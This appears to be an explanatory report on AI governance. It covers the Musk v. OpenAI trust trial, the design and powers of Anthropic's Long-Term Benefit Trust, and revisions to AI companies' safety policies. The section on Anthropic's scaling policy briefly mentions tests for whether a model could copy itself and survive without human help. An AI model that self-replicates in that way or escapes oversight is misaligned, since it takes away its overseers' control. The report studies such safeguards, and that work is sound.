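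The judge left the question of whether a trust existed for trial. A gift for an organization's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" does, even though the hospital already does research. Musk testified that he had attached two terms to his donations, that OpenAI stay open source and that it stay a nonprofit. OpenAI said he had attached none. At trial, Musk also argued that OpenAI had solicited his donations and so came under California's law on charitable fundraising, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). OpenAI denied that this law could create a trust here.

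### The trial and the verdict

The trial began on 27 April 2026 before a nine-person advisory jury, whose verdict the judge could accept or reject. The verdict form had eight questions, starting with whether Musk had sued in time, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Finet explains. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the first claim was late if the clock had started before 5 August 2021, and the second if it had started before 5 August 2022. For Microsoft, which he added to the case later, the cutoff was in November 2021. Under California's *discovery rule*, the clock does not start until the plaintiff knows, or could have learned with reasonable diligence, that he may have been wronged.

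The two sides disagreed about when the time limit for suing began to run. OpenAI pointed to 2017, when Musk's direct donations stopped, and 2019, when it set up the for-profit subsidiary. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to settle the question herself because it depended on disputed facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

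On 18 May, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and it did not decide the other questions. Before the verdict, the judge had started hearing evidence on remedies, including testimony from Musk's expert on how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. The judge accepted the verdict as the court's own and immediately dismissed all three claims, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

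As a result, no jury or judge has ruled on whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI breached it, or whether Microsoft helped. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict was "substantive" and that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The jury may have believed that, but its answer concerned only the date. In an interview with The American Lawyer (2026), Savitt also said that Musk had no standing, although Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that he did.

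She promised a short written ruling to follow her oral one. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. By 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Those claims could delay the appeal, because a party normally cannot appeal until the judge has resolved the whole case or entered a separate final judgment on part of it. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, so Musk's best chance is probably to argue that the jury applied the wrong legal test for when the time limit for suing starts.

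### When does a gradual change become a breach?

Musk's difficulty was that OpenAI changed in stages, and he knew about many of them.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The founders discussed a for-profit arm | Suspected he was being "swindled" and stopped his quarterly gifts |
| August 2018 | Altman drafted terms for a for-profit subsidiary | Received the draft and did not reply |
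| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the subsidiary | Asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion | Admitted at trial that he had known |
| September 2020 | Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 model | Wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" and made his last payment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | Said that this was when he understood the breach |

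The jury's finding is easy to defend because Musk wrote publicly in 2020 that OpenAI had been captured, so he could hardly say later that he had no reason to suspect it.

Yet Musk would have had a hard case in 2019. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, investors' returns were capped, and Altman had told him that investors "should never expect a profit". OpenAI could have answered that nothing had gone wrong. Musk also lacked some of the most important facts. The January 2026 order found no evidence that Altman had told him that the cap was above $250 billion, or that OpenAI had moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. According to *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), Musk testified that after his 2020 comment, Altman assured him that OpenAI was keeping to its nonprofit mission. Such reassurance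 can persuade a donor to wait while the time limit for suing runs.

An AI safety promise could erode in the same way. Suppose a developer agrees to give an outside tester eight weeks with each new model, then cuts a week every year. A lawsuit over the first lost week would look petty. After five cuts the tester gets three weeks, and a plaintiff sues six months later under a three-year limit. If the court treats the cuts as a single breach starting with the first, the whole claim is too late. If it treats each cut as a new breach, she can challenge only the last three, so the most she can win back is a six-week test.

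California sometimes takes the second approach. In 2013 its Supreme Court allowed a customer who alleged repeated overcharging on a copier lease to sue over the recent charges, even though he had known of the problem for years. That reasoning fits monthly bills better than a corporate restructuring, in which one early decision may lead to everything that follows.

### Time limits and rival plaintiffs

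There are still good reasons for time limits. Witnesses forget, and people come to rely on arrangements that nobody has challenged. In 2019, a judge might have ordered OpenAI to move its staff and technology back into the nonprofit at modest cost. By the trial, outside investors and employees owned most of a far more valuable company. Without a deadline, a donor could also wait and sue only if the charity's new business became valuable.

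California law gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, longer than Musk had, so the verdict against Musk does not prevent the state from challenging OpenAI's 2019 decisions. Attorney General Bonta's agreement not to oppose the 2025 restructuring is probably a larger obstacle to such a suit than the deadline.

Musk was an awkward advocate for OpenAI's mission. He had wanted control of any for-profit arm and proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. He launched xAI in 2023 and sued about a year and a half later, three months after xAI gave up its own status as a benefit corporation. Gonzalez Rogers called the trial "a gigantic irony". She excluded most evidence about AI safety because the claim concerned a charitable trust, not whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

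Few people would pay for a case like this without a selfish motive, and having one does not make their claim false. But a competitor may seek the wrong remedy. Musk asked for OpenAI's leaders to be removed and the company broken up, which would have helped xAI whether or not it helped the public. A competitor can also drop a strong claim in return for a private benefit. Making such a plaintiff a relator, who pays for the case while the attorney general controls it, would reduce both risks, but the attorney general can refuse permission.

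### What a donor could put in writing

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that it would be unusual to base a donor's rights on a contract among a charity's founders instead of a gift agreement with the charity. A signed agreement could have removed most of the obstacles Musk faced.

| Obstacle in Musk's case | Possible term |
|---|---|
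| OpenAI said the gifts had no conditions | The charity holds the money in trust for a stated purpose, and the agreement lists acts that would breach it |
| OpenAI disputed his standing | The donor and a named independent charity may each sue to enforce the terms |
| The money came through intermediaries | The charity signs the terms directly with the donor, whoever sends the money |
| The mission changed in small steps | The charity gives written notice before moving staff or technology to another entity, and certifies every year that it has kept the terms |
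| The clock ran while he waited | The agreement sets its own deadline, which runs from the charity's written notice |
| He became a competitor | His right to sue passes to the independent charity if he starts or funds a rival |

Even if an organization drifted from its commitments gradually, each yearly certificate would be a dated statement that is either true or false. The choice of law also affects how long a party has to sue. California allows four years for a written contract and two for an unwritten one. Delaware lets the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 choose a period of up to 20 years.

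The agreement could also include a fallback that moves the money to another charity, like the one in the UCLA gift. That would have achieved little at OpenAI, because Musk's $38 million, though a large part of its early budget, was trivial beside Microsoft's $13 billion. A more useful term would have required the independent charity's consent before OpenAI moved its technology and staff out of the nonprofit. Musk's best chance to obtain that term was before his first payment, while OpenAI still depended on him for money.

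## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the stock listing

Musk's best chance to get an independent guardian for OpenAI was before he paid anything. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, planned for one in their company's first major funding round, in 2021. The investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later elect some of the directors. In 2023 Anthropic turned this into the Long-Term Benefit Trust. By the time the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats.

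### The 2023 design

Anthropic said the trust addresses a gap in the law on public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors are accountable only to stockholders. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder" with no money at stake. The trust's Class T stock lets it elect and remove some of the directors.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describe its terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a Delaware purpose trust with five voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution serves as an additional trustee, mainly to keep the trust under that state's law and courts. Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider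 whether to keep them.

The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It also gave investors from its third main funding round onwards their own board seat.

The trustees can choose directors, ask for information and receive advance notice of certain major actions, but they cannot give orders to the company. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in everyday business. It suggested they could make sure its leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, before trying to be first to market.

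The trust's purpose matches the company's, so the trustees must make sure that Anthropic balances its investors' financial interests against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's certificate goes further on paper, because it requires directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. An Anthropic trustee who gave no weight to investors' financial interests might be breaching the trust.

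The company can sue over such a breach, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They have an obvious reason to sue trustees who are too cautious but little reason to sue trustees who do nothing. Members of the public cannot sue, and an attorney general probably could not either, since a trust that must also look after investors' returns is unlikely to count as charitable.

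### Could the stockholders cancel the trust?

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes in it. According to Morley and his co-authors, the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company originally shared one set of amendment rules. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe", and the required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

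Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, thought this failsafe might defeat the whole arrangement. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), he pointed out that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority, and that outsiders did not know who held the voting shares. If a few investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees would keep their power only while those investors approved of how they used it. The stockholders might never need to vote, because trustees may avoid decisions they expect would lose them their powers. He objected that Anthropic took credit for the trust while withholding the terms that would show whether it worked.

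Anthropic answered part of this in 2024. Its lawyer Brian Israel told Time that Amazon and Google, its largest corporate backers, held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count in any supermajority. Stein-Perlman then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the state of Delaware and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that changing its provisions on the trust required a special stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the directors. That would be four directors on a board of five or six on a board of seven, so two directors loyal to the trust could block an amendment in either case.

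The stockholder threshold was also high. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated check of claims about the certificate, the threshold's final form could be met with 85% of the voting power. The alternative started from 75% of the voting common stock held by the founders. These figures applied from one year after the trust's powers had fully phased in, which would be November 2025 if the phase-in finished on the schedule Time reported.

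Stein-Perlman considered the certificate mildly reassuring, but his main concern remained. The certificate protects the trust's Class T shares, while the trust agreement determines who controls the trust. If stockholders could rewrite that agreement, they could change who votes the shares without altering the shares themselves.

| Document | Who could change the trust or its powers |
|---|---|
| Trust agreement, certificate and contracts, as the lawyers described them in 2023 | Trustees and stockholders together; trustees and directors together, until the trust could elect a majority; or a supermajority of stockholders alone |
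| Certificate of incorporation, as Stein-Perlman read it in 2024 | Stockholders who met a special threshold, with the approval of 75% of the directors |
| Certificate as amended in September 2026 | No stockholder override; turning Class T into ordinary stock needed the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes |

The last row comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a summary written shortly before the listing. The summary infers that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. As late as 22 October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the investors being courted did not know the trust's terms.

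Four days later Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure that American companies must file before they sell shares to the public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the filing's exhibits, which include the trust and founder agreements (99.1 and 99.2) and the charter and bylaws (3.1 to 3.5). Stein-Perlman had asked for the trust agreement more than two years earlier, but Anthropic released it because of securities law rather than public criticism. Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, so none of the rules in the table should be assumed to be current.

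### How slowly the trustees used their power

The original committee was due to elect its first director in 2023. The trustees appointed their first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. He effectively replaced the departing director Luke Muehlhauser, so the board stayed at four members instead of growing to five. By November 2024 the trust was supposed to have the right to fill three of five seats. It appointed its next director, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025.

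When Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were a majority. This was ahead of the four-year deadline Anthropic had set in 2023, but about 17 months after the trustees could have had their majority. The majority lasted five weeks, until Kreps resigned on 22 May. His departure left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and his seat was still empty in early October.

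The trustees were also slow to replace members who left. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Of the original trustees, these two had the most relevant expertise in AI risk. The next new trustee, Richard Fontaine, did not join until June 2025. Anthropic announced another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in January 2026, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

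Some of the delays may have innocent explanations. Good candidates for the job are busy, and many would have to give up investments or other roles. The trustees may also have been content with the existing directors. But the delays left the trustees with less influence than Anthropic's descriptions of the trust suggested. If they had strongly disagreed with the company's leaders in the summer of 2026, they would have had to fill a seat before they could count on a majority.

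### Five classes of stock

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported. By then it had five classes of common stock. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the sale, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

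| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters and on directors outside the trust's seats | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
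| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusual because the founders' votes do not depend on how many shares they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they could give away 98% and keep the same control. Their single Class F share also keeps its 50.1% however much new stock Anthropic issues.

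If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their Class F vote splits in the same proportion as the public vote. For example, if public investors back a proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F vote also splits 60% to 40%, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. Public investors therefore decide the result when the founders are deadlocked, but Anthropic warns in the S-1 that their votes will rarely change the result otherwise.

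Two arrangements give the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his staff further influence. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic shares have given him irrevocable authority to vote them. Employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, staff revolted informally. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, but only on a narrow set of questions.

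The founders' votes changed the trust's position as well. Before the listing, the question was whether outside investors could gather a large enough supermajority to override the trustees. If an 85% threshold applied and Class F counted towards it, all the other stockholders together would have only 49.9% and could not reach it without the founders. The founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. The trustees would therefore be safe from investors as long as the founders supported them, but much less safe in a dispute with the founders, particularly if delay was costing investors money.

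The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Giving away 80% would still leave each with about $4 billion.

### When Class F or Class T ends

The Class F share disappears once the company that owns it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Public stockholders would then elect the directors the trust does not appoint. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, explains that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. A hostile buyer could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. This would slow a takeover most if Class T had also disappeared, because a buyer could not win a board majority by election while the trust appointed four directors.

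Class T has no expiry date, but Anthropic has planned for its loss or its transfer to someone not bound by the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but would no longer answer to the trustees. While Class F lasts, the founders' 50.1% could supply the majority needed to remove that purpose, unless the charter requires a larger one, but the board must propose the change first. With Class T in place, the trust's appointees can refuse to propose it.

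Delaware's general corporate law also gives a class of stock a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its rights. This helps explain why loops found no way for stockholders to override the trust through the certificate. A merger can sometimes avoid such a vote, depending on the charter's wording, but the board has to approve a merger too.

### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

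Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in three weeks. The trustees think the safety tests are inadequate, but Dario Amodei wants to go ahead.

1. **The trustees need to know about the problem.** They can request any information reasonably related to their purpose, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The September certificate entitled the trust to advance notice if Anthropic was about to transfer a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. An ordinary product launch is not obviously a transfer.

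2. **They ask the directors to act.** The trustees can't order a delay themselves. The board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two directors from the trust's seats, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. They would be the natural people to approach. But directors owe their duties to the company and may decide that the trustees are wrong.

3. **The full board votes.** If all four of the trust's seats are occupied and their holders agree, they can order a delay by four votes to three. If one seat is empty, the vote may be three to three. Under the September certificate, the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so Amodei could then approve the release himself.

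4. **The trustees change the directors.** If one of their appointees sides with Amodei, or a seat is vacant, they can elect someone who shares their concern. A sole stockholder can normally do this by signing a document, without calling a meeting, so it might take only a day if they already had a willing candidate. If they have to search for one, the model will probably be out first. The four trustees in office at the time of the filing could also split two to two.

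5. **The board enforces its decision.** If Amodei ignores an order to wait, a majority of the directors can dismiss him. They cannot remove him as a director, because the founders' votes control his seat. He could not break a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion would fail anyway.

The founders could not lawfully remove the trust's directors in response. They could try to win over enough stockholders to change the trust, or the company could sue the trustees for breaching the trust's terms. The founders could also resign, perhaps with much of the staff, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Amodei would know that the trustees had to decide whether delaying one model was worth that risk.

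Anthropic runs its most advanced models on computers it controls or rents, so the directors could withdraw a model after its release. That makes a late decision more useful than it would be for a model that anyone can download. Withdrawing a model would not undo harm that users had already caused with it.

On paper, the trustees can stop a release if they learn of the danger early, agree among themselves and have four dependable directors. Their power is weakest when time is short. They could easily improve their position by filling every seat promptly and keeping a list of people ready to serve.

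### What it costs to sue

Stockholders can also sue over how the directors balance profit and mission. The listing cut the stake they need to do so from 2% of the company to $2 million worth of shares.

The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its own charitable fund were about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Two percent of the company would be about 340 million shares, costing $28 billion at the offer price of $83. A plaintiff needs only 24,097 shares to reach $2 million at that price, and fewer if the price rises. A hundred people could meet the $2 million threshold together if each owned 241 shares, worth about $20,000.

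A charity or a group of concerned employees could afford that, but so could a hedge fund, which could argue that the directors had given up too much profit for safety. Delaware's lenient standard protects directors from either kind of plaintiff if they were informed and had no conflict of interest. The right is therefore most useful against a board that never considered the mission or whose members had a personal stake in the decision. It also covers only the directors, so stockholders who want to enforce the trust must meet the separate ownership requirements in the trust agreement.

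### Who chooses the trustees

Morley and his co-authors present the trust as a compromise. The trustees are independent because they elect one another and own no stake in the company, and they stay informed because they have to work closely with its leaders. Anthropic was more modest about the arrangement in 2023, writing, "We're not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate."

The case for independent trustees has some force. If stockholders chose the trustees, the trust would add little to an ordinary board election. If the chief executive chose them, they could hardly restrain him. Government appointment would bring in different political interests. And a trustee with no shares can support an expensive delay without losing money.

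The compromise still gives the company a good deal of influence over the trustees. Its board picked the first ones, and its chief executive must be consulted about every later one. An outspoken trustee can lose the position within a year if the other trustees prefer someone quieter. Fried and Reiter's objection to self-appointed mission guardians also applies here, because nobody outside the group can replace trustees who have grown complacent.

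The trustees' expertise is another concern. When Anthropic filed for its listing, the trust had four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Stubbs had joined only that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

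These trustees are accomplished and have no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, and Stubbs can follow a technical argument. But unlike Christiano, none of them made a career in AI safety research. If Anthropic's researchers told them that a model's safety tests were adequate, they would need outside advisers to judge whether that was true. OpenAI's foundation now has Christiano on its board, but that board is less independent, because most of its other directors also sit on the company's board.

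Anthropic's management also has a role in choosing directors. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating committee to be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Any power the committee has to vet or delay the trustees' candidates would give management a say over the people who are supposed to supervise it. A rule that the trustees' choice stands unless the committee objects within a few days would limit that influence.

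Some of the trust's work has become more visible. Anthropic has promised a yearly public report, which is more than Delaware requires, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. Outsiders can compare yearly statements to see what changes. The statements would be more informative if the trustees also disclosed when they had disagreed with the company and what happened afterwards.

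### What foundation-owned companies can tell us

The closest large body of evidence comes from Denmark, where foundations control many well-known companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues compared these companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. They found that foundations kept their stakes longer, and that foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often and borrowed less. In a widely quoted estimate from this research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survived at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies.

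Foundation ownership probably does not explain the whole difference. A founder usually gives a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so weak young companies rarely enter the group. Suppose every company has a 5% chance of failing each year, whoever owns it. About 13% of new companies would reach 40 years, compared with 36% of companies that were already 20 years old when they passed to a foundation. Foundation ownership would seem to almost triple a company's chances even though it had no effect. The reported gap is larger than that, so ownership may explain some of it, but the size of the gap depends heavily on when researchers start counting.

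A study by Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann is more relevant to the design of a guardian. They examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 and found that companies performed better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management, a measure they called "managerial distance". This does not prove that separation caused the better results, since well-run groups may also choose to keep their boards apart. Still, the finding favors Anthropic's arrangement, in which outsiders hold the trust's votes, over OpenAI's overlapping boards.

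Survival and profit are poor measures of whether a guardian would keep a costly safety promise. It helps to know whether a foundation will confront a board, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, while the directors proposed a more gradual change. On 21 October the company announced that its chair and six other independent directors would leave. Less than four weeks later, shareholders elected new directors, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company.

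The foundation could do this because it controlled about 77% of the votes while owning about 28% of the capital. Its action is good evidence that an owner insulated from the stock market will sometimes use its power decisively. But the foundation acted to restore the company's commercial position, which also supports its own income, and many investors wanted better results too. Anthropic's trustees would more likely have to act against investors' wishes, over a danger that might never occur.

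Danish business foundations also answer to a public supervisor, the Danish Business Authority, which can step in if a board neglects its duties. Anthropic's trust has no equivalent. Another difference is that Novo Nordisk's foundation could turn to Sørensen, who had been the company's chief executive for 16 years and could take over at once. But relying on him reduced the separation that Hansmann and Thomsen associated with better performance. Anthropic's trustees could prepare for a similar confrontation while keeping their distance by recruiting candidates who understand AI development but do not work for the company.

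## Safety policies that AI companies write and revise themselves

The directors whom Anthropic's trustees elect also vote on changes to the company's safety policy, which sets out when Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards. Most large AI developers have a similar policy. Each company writes and interprets its own policy and can rewrite it, so a later custodian can drop a promise far more easily than the Barnes trustees or Qt's owners could. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

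### Thresholds, safeguards and a pause

A frontier safety policy covers a developer's most advanced models. It defines *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. For each threshold, it describes the safeguards the company should have, such as filters on users' requests or protection against theft of the model's weights. It also has to specify what the company will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, and the strictest option is to stop developing the model.

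The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tests for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. Before releasing one, it had to confirm that leading experts could not get useful help from the model after dozens of hours of trying on each dangerous subject.

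The policy was also meant to catch a dangerous model before it was finished. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the warning line at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just under the line at one test would then be at most four times over the line at the next, which is still below the danger point.

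Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety work fell behind. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic made smaller changes first. In October 2024, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. That May, eight days before releasing its first model with level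 3 protections, it decided that level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, rushing a test can be worse than running it late. But several of the changes relaxed a rule that the company had already failed to meet or would soon have had to meet. Outsiders would see the same pattern if the company were gradually weakening its commitments.

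The main promise remained in place through all the earlier revisions. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that promise.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises a delay only in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
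| If rivals' models are already dangerous | This is no reason to lower a model's safety level | Anthropic may count it in favor of going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
| The strictest safeguards | Commitments by Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for new safeguards | Commitments to define them before reaching the next level | Public goals, "not hard commitments", on which Anthropic grades itself |

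Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the two situations in an appendix. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches them.

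Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, which may be the most likely case, because the first doesn't apply when the race is close and the second doesn't apply when a competitor is careless.

In return, the rewrite requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees can therefore withhold consent to the report, but not to the policy. In April 2026 the company also let the trustees demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer.

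### Who approved the change, and why

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. The trustees can object to an amendment but cannot veto it. In February 2026, the directors they had elected were not yet a majority of the board.

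Anthropic called its reason a collective action problem. It argued that the risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected the rule to become harmful.

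Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admitted that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

He is right that the board could always amend the policy, but readers of the 2023 text had good reason for that impression. The only substantial loosening it described was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models at Anthropic.

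### The critics' case

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, reports that many close observers accused Anthropic of breaking its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. People may have joined Anthropic, invested in it or argued against regulating it partly because they believed the promise. If so, they had no remedy, because the policy was not a contract with any of them.

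*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, was more sympathetic. The group thought it better for Anthropic to be candid about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep, but worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The broadest criticism, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came out on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself describes as dangerous, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories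 included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, had also signed.

The coalition's members agree on less than its size suggests, since some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up. The word "quietly" is also hard to defend, because Anthropic announced the February rewrite, explained it and kept every earlier version online. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate, but the statement does not address whether this made the company less safe than its competitors.

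### When is a lone pause worthwhile?

OpenAI had addressed the same problem in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Under the revised version, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

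This clause is narrower than Anthropic's revision because it applies only after a rival's actual release, while Anthropic acted on a forecast. The last condition is weak because OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still have stronger ones than a rival with almost none. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, although the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more.

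Both companies rely on the claim that a developer bound by commitments its rivals don't share may lose ground without making anyone safer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to about 4%. For the pause to do no good, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise by about half, to roughly 3%.

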